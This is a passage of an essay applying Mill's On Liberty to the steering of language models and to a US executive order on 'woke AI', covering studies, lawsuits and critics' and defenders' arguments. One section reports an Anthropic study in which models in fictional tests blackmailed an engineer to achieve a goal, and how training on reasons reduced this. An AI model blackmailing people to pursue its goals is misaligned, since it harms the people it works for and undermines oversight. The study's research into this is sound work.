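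Mill thought forgetting what a belief means was more serious than forgetting the grounds for it, and his main example was Christianity. The Christians of his day sincerely accepted that the poor are blessed, but in practice they followed the customs of their class or nation. He believed the early Christians had been quite different, because they had to defend their creed against a hostile world. Once a doctrine has won, or has stopped spreading, people inherit it instead of adopting it, and its teachers and learners "go to sleep at their post".

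The historical evidence for this is fairly weak. A persecuted sect attracts committed people and drives away the lukewarm, so its members would probably live by their creed more strictly even if argument had no effect on them. Giving one's money to the poor is also hard, even for someone who has often debated whether to do it. Mill acknowledged other causes. His claim that people forget the grounds for unchallenged beliefs is easier to test, because a researcher can ask people to explain what they believe.

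### Devil's advocates and settled questions

Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from believers "who defend them in earnest", and not only from their own teachers, who would state the arguments in their own way and add a refutation. But he also said that if an important truth has no opponents, people must imagine some and supply them with the best arguments a devil's advocate could devise.

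A devil's advocate doesn't believe what he argues, so the two pieces of advice are in some tension. They are compatible if Mill valued sincerity mainly because sincere people tend to make the strongest case. On that reading, an LLM could be a good devil's advocate, since it was trained on a great deal of text by people who meant what they wrote. A developer that steered the model away from those people's conclusions could easily spoil it for this purpose, because the user would get the opposing case as a hostile teacher would present it.

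Mill conceded that more questions become settled as knowledge improves, and he welcomed this. He thought one could almost measure human well-being by the number and importance of the truths that nobody disputes any longer. But once everyone agrees, people no longer have to defend their beliefs against opponents, so he wanted teachers to find some "contrivance" that would press the difficulties on a student as a determined opponent would. The Socratic dialogues had done this by showing people that they didn't understand opinions they had picked up from others. Medieval universities had made students argue both sides in formal disputations, although these were flawed because their premises came from authority. Mill complained that the education of his own time had nothing to replace either.

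Mill would therefore not have objected to an LLM that states flatly that the Earth goes around the Sun, but he would have wanted it to explain, to anyone who asked, why intelligent astronomers once thought otherwise and what proved them wrong.

### Truths that people hold on trust

A patient who takes an antibiotic for pneumonia on her doctor's word has a true belief and a good reason for it. She would gain little from studying the case against it. People are right to hold most truths this way, because nobody has time to study the objections to all of them. If Mill meant that everyone should hear every belief contested, his standard is impossible to meet.

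Mill anticipated the objection that ordinary people can leave it to specialists to know the difficulties and answer them. He replied that specialists can answer only the objections that somebody has been free to raise, and that they can't know whether an answer is satisfactory unless the objectors may say that it isn't. The Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books but kept the books from the laity. Mill admitted that this gave the clergy some mental training, but he thought it unworkable in a modern country, where whatever the educated read will reach everyone else.

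This reply shows that somebody must hear the other side, but not that the patient must, so the objection succeeds for beliefs like hers. The dead-dogma argument is much stronger for beliefs that people must apply themselves. A voter who supports free trade on trust has no equivalent of a doctor to tell her whether a particular tariff is a justified exception. Mill also predicted that beliefs held without grounds tend to collapse "before the slightest semblance of an argument". Someone who has heard only that a vaccine is safe may well stop believing it after learning of one real side effect.

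LLMs complicate this division of labor because doctors and patients can use the same model. A developer could imitate the Church by selling an unsteered model to approved specialists and a steered one to the public. If the developer steers every version, the specialists everyone else relies on will also hear less of the other side, at least from the model.

### Whether AI answers weaken people's grasp of reasons

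Suppose a developer trains a model to affirm that nuclear power is safer than coal and to leave out the opposing arguments. A user who asks about it gets a true belief, perhaps with a few supporting facts, but has no reply when her neighbor brings up Chernobyl. She doesn't know the grounds of her belief in Mill's sense, which requires being able to answer objections to it.

No experiment described here steered a model and then tested whether users could defend what they had learned. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary AI answers. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments in which 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either an LLM's summary or standard web search. Those who used the summaries reported shallower knowledge. Some participants then wrote advice based on what they had learned. infoDOCKET (2025),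 a news site for librarians, reports that 1,501 evaluators, who did not know where the advice came from, rated the LLM users' advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy.

One of the researchers explained in an essay on Gizmodo that the difference between LLM users and web searchers remained when both groups saw an identical set of facts, which suggests it was not only due to LLM users seeing less varied information. The proposed explanation is that people who search the web have to find, interpret and combine sources for themselves. If so, readers of even a perfectly balanced summary would understand less than people who searched, and Mill's remedy of adding the other side would only partly make up the difference.

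People may also fail to notice the loss. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, gave 85 participants at European universities an academic concept to learn and a logic puzzle to solve. Students who used a standard chatbot learned the least but were left highly confident in their understanding. Three other designs made students do more of the work. Guided hints produced the largest gains, and explanations from a "future self" brought confidence closest to actual understanding. The third, a contrastive design, was based on students' remarks that wrong answers and alternative approaches made them stop and think. It came first on neither measure, which is mildly discouraging for Mill because it was the design closest to his proposal.

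Other research on education is more favorable to AI. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, which generally associate LLM use with moderate to large gains in achievement and smaller gains in higher-order reasoning. One found weaker and more fragile effects on students' autonomy and agency. Unlike most people who ask a chatbot about a tariff, students in a course have teachers and exams that make them explain themselves.

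### Whether AI opponents strengthen it

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the effect of arguments on both sides. They showed high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging which answers were right. They knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems, so they had to decide whether to trust the AI. Each participant saw one kind of supporting material. The table shows how often they accepted right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy rates.

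| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer is correct | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full working | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the working | 65% | 52% |

A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Only arguments on both sides clearly raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so a gap of eleven points could be chance. Exam problems also have agreed answers, unlike most of the questions Mill cared about.

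On contested questions, it seems to matter when people get an LLM's help. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants had to argue whether a city should accept a $19 million offer. Those who could use an LLM from the start repeated many of its arguments and appeared to deliberate less on their own afterward. Those who had time to think before getting the LLM showed less myside bias, the habit of considering mainly arguments for one's own side, than people with no LLM. They apparently used it to check for points they had overlooked. Mill's devil's advocate likewise needs an existing opinion to challenge.

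An AI can also add arguments to a group discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomized trials, mostly with groups of five, in which a bot introduced arguments nobody had raised. The range of arguments widened even when participants knew the bot was an AI.

It is hard to tell whether people who change their minds have understood anything. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants from two age groups reversed more than 30% of their judgments about moral dilemmas after reading an LLM's counterarguments. The experiment could not show whether they had reflected or conformed, and the dilemmas had no correct answers to compare the judgments with. *Just the Facts* (2026) offers better evidence that reasons make a difference. Its AI talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. When told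 to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, the AI reduced belief by about seven points less than the standard version did. Halving the length of its replies, or warning people that it would try to persuade them, made no credible difference. A model that refused to discuss the conspiracy theories could not have offered people that evidence and reasoning.

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype website based directly on Mill's three reasons for hearing opponents. It runs on Meta's LLM Llama 3. A user picks a topic such as abortion, immigration or war and narrows it to a concrete question. One AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for her to correct. A second agent uses the summary to construct an opponent with its own values, claims and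 commitments. A third argues from that position and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values. Other LLMs then analyze the conversation and show her where the positions agreed, where they differed, and how far she acknowledged uncertainty.

The team fixed the opponent's position before the argument began because LLMs tend to drift toward agreement with the user. The team does not count a move to the middle as success, since a person who goes from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale may just be tired or deferential. The aim is for her to understand her own values and where they differ from a coherent alternative.

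Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER and discussed its risks at a seminar in February 2026, but nobody has yet tested whether it improves users' understanding. The risks include that people will come to prefer arguing with a machine, adopt its wording for their own beliefs, treat the conversation as a contest, or become more entrenched in their views. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also worry that political and moral biases in the underlying model will narrow the range of opponents it can produce. Steering would narrow that range further, because a tool built on a model that avoids a conclusion would have trouble arguing for it. Like the medieval disputation, such a tool would take some of its premises from authority.

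### Models as holders of dogma

Mill's argument is about people. Some researchers have looked for something similar in AI models, but the comparison is at most an analogy, because a model can produce an opinion without holding it as a person does.

Inspired by *On Liberty*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) built *MILLSTONE*, a benchmark that measures how far arguments move a model's stance. They collected 107 disputed issues, with human-written arguments on both sides, from the debate pages of Encyclopaedia Britannica. Models had to choose a side in response to a neutral prompt, first with no arguments and then with arguments that were balanced, three to one, or all on one side. The study tested nine models, all since replaced by newer ones. Five were tested on every issue, and the other four only on the ten issues that most divided the first five.

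When given no arguments, the models gave the same answer at least 95% of the time in 39% of the combinations of model and issue tested. Arguments often changed those answers. Llama 3.1 405B always condemned the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, when given only arguments against it. After the researchers added one argument in favor, the model condemned the law 6.7% of the time. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument shifted the stance by more than half.

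Triedman and Shmatikov concluded that the models are open-minded on most issues, but their scores support this less strongly. The score runs from 0 to 100 and counts a shift only if the model's most common answer flips. A model that starts wholly on one side, switches completely whenever most of the arguments favor the other, and stays where it was when the arguments are balanced would score about 33. On the full set, the models scored between 5 and 7.

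The closest parallel to dead dogma is a trained refusal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control in 83% of trials when the prompt contained no arguments. Refusals on such topics disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones, much as Mill expected of beliefs held without grounds. But a model can give way to an argument without understanding it. Triedman and Shmatikov say their score fundamentally measures susceptibility to manipulation, since anyone who can get the model to read a document can change its answer.

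In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic asked whether a model behaves better if its training includes reasons. Their fictional tests gave a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted the temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the researchers trained on new responses in which the assistant usually also discussed the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

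The examples that carried over best to new situations were quite different, with a user facing the ethical dilemma and the assistant giving thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this advice did as well on the tests as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, and the resulting model also behaved better on a broader assessment. Reasons alone may not explain this result. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehavior rose to 19%, so the quality and content of the advice mattered a great deal.

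Kutasov's team also worried that a model might memorize those principles without internalizing them, which is roughly Mill's complaint about Christians. Models that recalled the principles better tended to behave better. But the trained models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, and this gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

These results support the idea that reasons help a model apply a principle to unfamiliar cases. They give much weaker support to Mill's claim that a belief needs opponents. The assistant in the training examples considered the tempting option but always rejected it, and nobody argued in earnest for blackmail. This training is closer to teaching a student the grounds of an approved opinion, which Mill thought insufficient outside mathematics.

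The analogy fails in other ways. Mill feared that people who dare not follow an argument become timid and stunted, but these experiments don't show comparable damage to a model. Human beliefs fade as controversy dies down, whereas a trained model's weights stay the same until somebody retrains it. Developers also have good reason to want a model that no user can talk into blackmail, however good the argument. And a person may never have heard the opposing case, but that case may well have appeared many times in a steered model's pre-training data.

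## The view that the mandate makes the government the judge of truth

Executive Order 14319 requires agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral models, so government officials have to decide which models qualify. Critics think this makes those officials the judges of what is true, and Mill thought no authority was fit to judge that on everyone else's behalf.

### The critics' grounds

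On the day Trump signed the order, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to the heads of several AI companies, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the letters, which Senator Markey's office (2025) published, he called the effort "patently unconstitutional" and urged the companies to fight it. He denied that chatbots are biased against conservatives, but added that using political power to change the companies' speech would be unconstitutional even if they were. Similarly, Mill's objection to censorship doesn't depend on whether the censored opinion is true.

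The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) accepted that under the First Amendment, which protects speech from interference by the US government, agencies may limit their purchases to services that reflect the government's own viewpoint. But it argued that the government may not use this power to influence what information the public can get.

EFF also argued that the order would make models less accurate. Models learn from biased data, so they can be both unfair and wrong. By EFF's count, men appeared in over 90% of AI-generated images of judges, although 34% of real judges are women. Correcting this would make the model more accurate, as the truth-seeking principle requires. But the order's definition of DEI includes manipulating how the sexes appear in outputs, so an official could call the correction a violation.

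*Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, mainly objects to the order's vague wording. It cites Justice Antonin Scalia's 2015 warning that vague laws invite arbitrary power, and compares the order to content control in China, although China's rules apply to what the public uses and the order applies only to what agencies buy. *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, warns that agency leaders could stretch the ban on partisan judgments to cover reporting on intelligence leaks or their own conflicts of interest.

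White House officials gave some indication of what they meant. David Sacks, who helped design the order, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). In a story carried on Jewish World Review, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, objected that the order itself is not neutral because it rules out left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones.

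R Street, a free-market think tank, expected less harm. It thought the order was unlikely to change the market for LLMs or conflict with the First Amendment. Still, it agreed that key terms lack definitions, and it quoted Greg Lukianoff, a free speech advocate, who said that having the government decide what such principles mean in practice "is where things always get hairy." It also warned that each party would target different types of speech when in power.

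R Street was more worried about state laws that bind private developers directly, such as Colorado's 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination". That law mainly concerns AI used for decisions like hiring, so it is a poor example of steering a model's opinions. But R Street has a point about consistency, because anyone who objects on Mill's grounds to a Republican president's list of dogmas should object at least as strongly to a state legislature that imposes its own list on every developer.

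Markey, EFF, Brookings, the Brennan Center and R Street make their case without citing Mill. Markey argues on constitutional grounds, R Street mostly on practical ones, and the other three on both. Lukianoff's organization, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), comes closest to a theory of truth-seeking in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, where it hopes that AI will "widen the marketplace of ideas," a metaphor that is more Holmes's than Mill's.

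### The argument in Mill's terms

The critics' worries combine into an argument that Mill might have made. The order lists unconscious bias among the concepts under DEI and treats building it into a model as part of an ideological dogma. But psychologists disagree about how well tests of unconscious bias predict what people do, so an official has taken a side in an unresolved scientific dispute.

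Agencies then enforce this decision through contracts. A developer that thinks the official is mistaken can say so publicly, but it risks losing business if its model reflects that view. If the developer trains the model to leave out unconscious bias, a user who asks why employers interview fewer Black applicants than white ones will get other explanations, and nothing in the answer will show her that one is missing.

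The official has decided the question for the user without letting her hear the other side, which is what Mill calls an assumption of infallibility. The official may be right, but she would have received the same answer if he were wrong.

Calling unconscious bias a dogma doesn't help the official's case either, because Mill recommended debate as the remedy for dogma. If a model never mentions the concept, users don't learn the arguments for or against it.

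This argument has some gaps. The order doesn't prevent anyone from publishing research on unconscious bias, and it lets a model give a judgment when the user's prompt calls for one. Someone who asks about the evidence for unconscious bias should still get an answer. To show that the public loses something, a critic must therefore show that developers will remove more than the order requires, and that people outside the government will use the affected models.

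### How a federal contract could change a public model

Government Executive (2025), a magazine for federal managers, expected the order to affect the whole industry because the government buys so much. The Brennan Center's more specific explanation was that agencies and the public use much the same models. A student who asks ChatGPT about climate change for an assignment is likely to get an answer similar to the one an Environmental Protection Agency employee gets when evaluating grant applications. EFF likewise warned that features companies add to win contracts "often roll down to the user," and said that 60% of Americans get information from LLMs.

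Whether this happens depends largely on how a developer steers its model. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out in the podcast episode *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025) that a company can easily give agencies one system prompt and the public another. He thought it would be very hard to remove a viewpoint from a base model, which learns from an enormous amount of text.

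Post-training is harder to judge. A company could post-train a separate model for the government, but it would then have to test and maintain two models. It may well prefer to train one model that satisfies its most demanding customer, in which case everyone would get the government's version.

Vague terms could also lead companies to remove too much. The Brennan Center considered what would happen if they filtered out sensitive subjects. ChatGPT once refused to answer prompts about Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor, but would answer if the user typed "Jonathan L. Zittrain". A company that blocked questions about climate change would have to decide whether to also block "global warming" and "greenhouse gases". The center was more worried about methods users wouldn't notice, such as instructing a model to treat Trump's executive orders as authoritative or training it on articles that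 deny climate science.

A rough calculation shows why a company might avoid more answers than it has to. In July 2025, the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. If a company believes that a certain kind of answer has a 1% chance of losing it such an agreement, avoiding that answer is worth up to $2 million to the company, and few customers will cancel their subscriptions over one missing argument. The calculation depends on whether an official might object, and under vague terms an official might object to many answers that a clear rule would allow.

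The final GSA clause probably weakened this incentive, because it dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgments and capped contractors' liability for decommissioning costs. Contractors may also lose customers if their models are obviously evasive.

Companies might adjust before anyone asks them to. Markey thought the order gave them "significant financial incentives" to avoid speech that would upset the administration. The Brennan Center added that companies had reason to fear retaliation. Amazon claimed in a 2019 lawsuit that the first Trump administration had redirected a $10 billion cloud computing contract to Microsoft to punish Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post. In 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Elon Musk's SpaceX after the two men fell out, but he later backed down.

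None of these critics names a developer that changed a public model because of the order. They were writing soon after Trump signed it, and the Brennan Center said it was too early to know how companies would comply. It thought they might advertise their models as neutral and change little else. Google and Microsoft were among the providers that had not commented when WCCB Charlotte's *Trump’s order to block ‘woke’ AI in government* appeared.

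A year later, Will reported comments on the GSA clause from companies that were mostly worried about being responsible for models they don't control. One contractors' coalition wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality." It also warned of a chilling effect, meaning that contractors might use less AI, not that models would say less. The critics' prediction that federal requirements will spread into public models is plausible, but they have not documented a case of it.

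It would be hard to prove that the order had shifted a public model's answers, because companies change their models for many reasons. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher who took part in the podcast with Rozenshtein, described how xAI's chatbot Grok began to treat some prominent topics differently after Musk, its owner, complained that it paid too much attention to certain sources. This shows that a developer can shift a public model's answers, but the pressure came from the owner rather than a customer. To test for an effect of the order, a researcher could compare companies' public models before and after the companies signed federal contracts, using companies that don't sell to the government as a control group.

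### Whether a buyer may choose its tools

The usual reply to the critics is that a buyer may choose its tools. A government department doesn't censor a newspaper by canceling its subscription, and declining to buy a chatbot seems no different.

Rozenshtein gave this reply a legal basis. The government speech doctrine allows the government to take a viewpoint when it speaks, and he extended this to what it buys for its own use. His main precedent was *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to uphold rules that barred clinics from using federally funded family planning programs to counsel patients about abortion. The First Amendment protects such counseling, but the Court held that the government didn't have to pay for it.

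However, the government generally may not use its money to control what recipients say outside the program it is paying for. In 2013, the Court struck down a requirement that organizations receiving US money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Rozenshtein thought the order stayed within this limit because it covers only the models that agencies buy. A company may sell the public what he called "WokeGPT" and sell the government something else. In a written analysis, he also found the order "likely constitutional" and its principles reasonable but imperfectly articulated, according to *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

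EFF accepts that the government may buy according to its own viewpoint, so it disagrees with Rozenshtein more about the facts than the law. He said that if the order greatly changed how models communicate with ordinary users, someone could make a First Amendment argument on that basis. He didn't expect it to, partly because companies could comply by disclosing their system prompts.

The government would probably have a much weaker legal case if it regulated models directly. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that rules on what developers write in the documents setting out their models' values would face First Amendment problems. Rozenshtein suspected that the administration acted through procurement for this reason. He also doubted that any company would sue over the order, because AI companies want the government as a customer. If he is right, the absence of a lawsuit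 would be weak evidence that the companies don't object.

A challenge might well fail anyway. In October 2026, a federal judge in Maryland refused to block a different order, which requires contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities". Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reports that the judge did not think the order's critics had shown that it likely violates free speech.

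Mill's argument doesn't depend on where American courts draw the line, and he also considered governments that provide things instead of banning them. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he opposed a general system of state education, calling it a "contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another", but he would accept state schools as one of many competing experiments. By this standard, a government can buy whatever model it likes for its own work, as long as the public can choose among models that others have shaped differently.

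On Mill's view, the purchase becomes a problem if it makes the competing models more alike. This could happen without violating any company's rights, since a company might comply willingly. Mill also warned in that chapter that if the employees of banks, railways and universities all looked to the government for advancement, a free press would not be enough to keep the country free. Markey has a milder version of this worry about companies with large federal contracts.

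### Pressure without a contract

Officials can also press a developer to change or withdraw a model without using a rule or contract. Jacob Mchangama, director of the research organization The Future of Free Speech, argues that governments use threats and public shaming as well as regulation to influence chatbots. He cites a Senate hearing at which a Google executive explained that LLMs sometimes generate false information. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." She was angry that Google's open-source model Gemma had invented damaging falsehoods about her and a conservative activist. Google cut off consumers' access to the model the next day.

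Blackburn had a legitimate grievance, and nobody claimed the stories were true. But when Google withdrew the model, consumers also lost all the accurate answers it could have given them. The timing suggests that her demand influenced Google's decision, though Google may have had other reasons.

In another case, an official objected to a political judgment rather than a fabrication. In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. According to Brookings, he complained that their chatbots had placed Trump last when ranking the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE reports that he called ChatGPT's ranking "objectively" wrong, citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives.

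Those are reasonable points to make in a debate about the ranking. But Bailey treated the answer as a misrepresentation to consumers and threatened to investigate OpenAI. Nobody filed a lawsuit. FIRE has no doubt that the letter put considerable pressure on the company, but doesn't cite any change that OpenAI made in response. It also points out that Bailey had represented Missouri in a case that accused the Biden administration of pressuring social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19.

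European officials have made similar complaints. In October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority called chatbots from OpenAI, xAI and Mistral "unreliable and clearly biased" because their voting recommendations favored parties of the far left and far right. *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"* (Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, 2025) suggests that many Europeans would dismiss Trump's worries about political bias but share them when EU elections are at stake. Still, the Dutch authority issued its warning publicly, so anyone could repeat the test and dispute the result.

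Private pressure is harder to correct. Contractors could read the drafts of the GSA clause and object to them, and GSA eventually removed most of the neutrality language. If an official telephones a company instead, outsiders may never learn of the call. FIRE proposes a law that would require federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about moderating content. The law would not stop officials from applying pressure, but it would let other people know about the pressure and object to it.

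The government has also punished an AI company in a dispute that began over limits on use, not over the opinions of its model. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and in February 2026 the company refused a contract term allowing all lawful uses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon had acted on "the company's refusal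 to assent to a contract term" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026), not on its support for regulating AI. Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to reconsider. On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Neither court was ruling on the Unbiased AI Principles. But a company that has seen the government exclude a competitor for refusing one contract term has more reason to accept a neutrality term, even one it finds unclear, and to interpret it cautiously.

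## The view that the mandate removes dogma that developers built in

Defenders of Executive Order 14319 agree with its critics that nobody should settle political questions for the public through a chatbot. They think AI companies were already doing this and that the order makes them stop, or at least admit to it.

### The case in the defenders' own terms

In the opening lines of the order, published in the Federal Register, Trump predicted that AI would play a critical role in how Americans of all ages learn skills and get information. He argued that they would need reliable answers and that a social agenda built into a model could make its answers less accurate. He objected that DEI "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes".

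One of the fullest defenses came that week from Chris Rufo, a conservative strategist who has fought DEI programs at colleges and workplaces. David Sacks had asked him how to define "woke AI" and what principles would keep the government from buying it. In City Journal, a magazine of the free-market think tank the Manhattan Institute, Rufo argued that developers can't avoid choosing values, and that every company puts them somewhere, whether in a "constitution", a system card or a safety rubric. His main example was Anthropic, whose constitution for its models draws on the UN's declaration of human rights and, according to Rufo, on several concepts from critical race theory. He wrote that companies remain free to choose any ideology, but that the government will buy only models committed to truth and neutrality. He thinks the choice matters because forecasters imagine nearly all information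 passing through AI and shaping what billions of people perceive.

Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that Trump's order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" and only makes developers disclose how they intentionally guide a model. He rejected the comparison with China, where a regulator approves models before release and requires them to filter out subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Trump's order does not list answers that a model must give or withhold.

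### The developer as the fallible authority

Neither Rufo nor Chilson cites Mill, but their case fits his argument well. The people who train a model are as fallible as any censor. If they train it never to give the best argument for race-blind college admissions, they decide the question for every user who relies on the model, and most of those users won't know it. On this account, the order helps users because it makes the developer either drop this training or publish it, so they can either get the argument from the model or learn that it was trained not to give it.

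Mill would not have excused the developer for being a private company. He thought that social penalties did more than the law to suppress opinions in the England of his day, and that keeping a man from earning his living was as bad as imprisoning him. He wrote that social intolerance "induces men to disguise" their opinions, even though it "kills no one".

A company with a one-sided model might still be more like a partisan newspaper than a censor. Mill did not object to partisans who argue only their own side, as long as others can answer them. The defenders' case is therefore much stronger if the slant is hidden, because readers can discount a slant they know about. It is also stronger if competing models lean the same way, because otherwise readers could get the missing argument from one of them.

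### The Gemini images of 2024

The defenders' best-known example is an image generator that Google released in February 2024 as part of Gemini, its family of AI models. When one user asked for pictures of the American Founding Fathers, it produced Black, Asian and Native American men. It also produced ethnically diverse Vikings. Google's executives apologized, and the company withdrew the tool and fixed it. The first example in Trump's order closely matches this episode, though the order does not name Gemini.

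Google explained that uncorrected image generators tended to favor lighter-skinned people because of bias in the systems, and that it had overcompensated. It conceded that it had applied the correction even to "cases that should clearly not show a range", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), a story from the broadcaster NPR. Marc Andreessen, an investor and Trump adviser, called the result "100% intentional" and said that large teams at these companies write such policies and encode them. The two accounts overlap, because Google did intend to vary the people in its pictures, though it said it did not intend to do so in pictures of the eighteenth century.

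This is a good case for the defenders. Google built its view of how pictures of people should look into a product, which then misrepresented history. But leaving the generator alone would also have misled people. If someone had asked for pictures of American nurses, it might have shown too few with darker skin. Google had no accurate, untouched version to use instead, so it had to choose between distortions or find a better correction.

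Users caught the mistake because most people know roughly what George Washington looked like. They would find it much harder to spot a similar adjustment in an answer about why some groups earn less than others.

### State laws and "truthful outputs"

On December 11, 2025, Trump extended the argument from developers to state legislatures in an order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that state laws increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". His one example was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to alter their truthful outputs, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal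 ban on deceptive business practices overrides such laws. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

In one way this is closer to Mill's own subject than the July order is, because a state that requires a company to change a true answer is using the law to suppress that answer. Suppose a lender's model correctly predicts that 10% of applicants in one group and 16% in another will default. If the law led the lender to report 13% for both, both figures would be wrong.

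But a model's original output is not always the truthful one. A hiring model trained on a company's past promotions learns to predict whom the managers promoted. If they passed over capable women, raising the model's scores for women could make it better at predicting who will do the job well. An official applying the phrase "truthful outputs" has to decide which of these situations a law addresses.

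The order gave the FTC 90 days, but the commission announced its proposal on July 1, 2026, more than three months late. It took comments until July 31 on the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The commission reasoned that consumers expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate outputs, so companies that steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" are likely to deceive them "absent adequate disclaimers" (quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*). By this reasoning, a company that quietly steers its model to comply with a state law while marketing it as accurate would also be deceiving its customers. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports the commission's argument that the state law has to give way because a state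 can't require a company to break federal law.

The Justice Department had already joined a federal lawsuit over the Colorado law in April. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) notes that Colorado has since revised the law. The FTC does not seem to have issued a final statement. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), by another law firm, BCLP, points out that policy statements are normally the least binding kind of agency guidance and that the FTC's proposed one stresses disclosure over prohibition.

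The FTC's proposal comes closest to Mill in its emphasis on disclosure, since a notice would let users discount steered answers. But it also reaches well beyond government purchasing. It would police the answers models give to everyone, in a private market that Trump had been hesitant to regulate in July 2025.

EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the statement because it would make the agency "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate". This objection is weaker where a company has hidden an instruction to favor one side of a debate, because the FTC could prove that the instruction existed without deciding which side was right. But where the FTC says that a state law alters a truthful output, it has to say what the truth is, and EFF's objection seems correct.

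In the December order, Trump asked his advisers to draft federal legislation overriding state AI laws, but told them to exempt otherwise lawful rules on what AI a state government buys, so a state could presumably copy the July order and name a different dogma.

### How far models lean

Researchers can measure whether competing models lean the same way. In June 2026, The Washington Post published a test of six leading chatbots, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The Post asked them political questions and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

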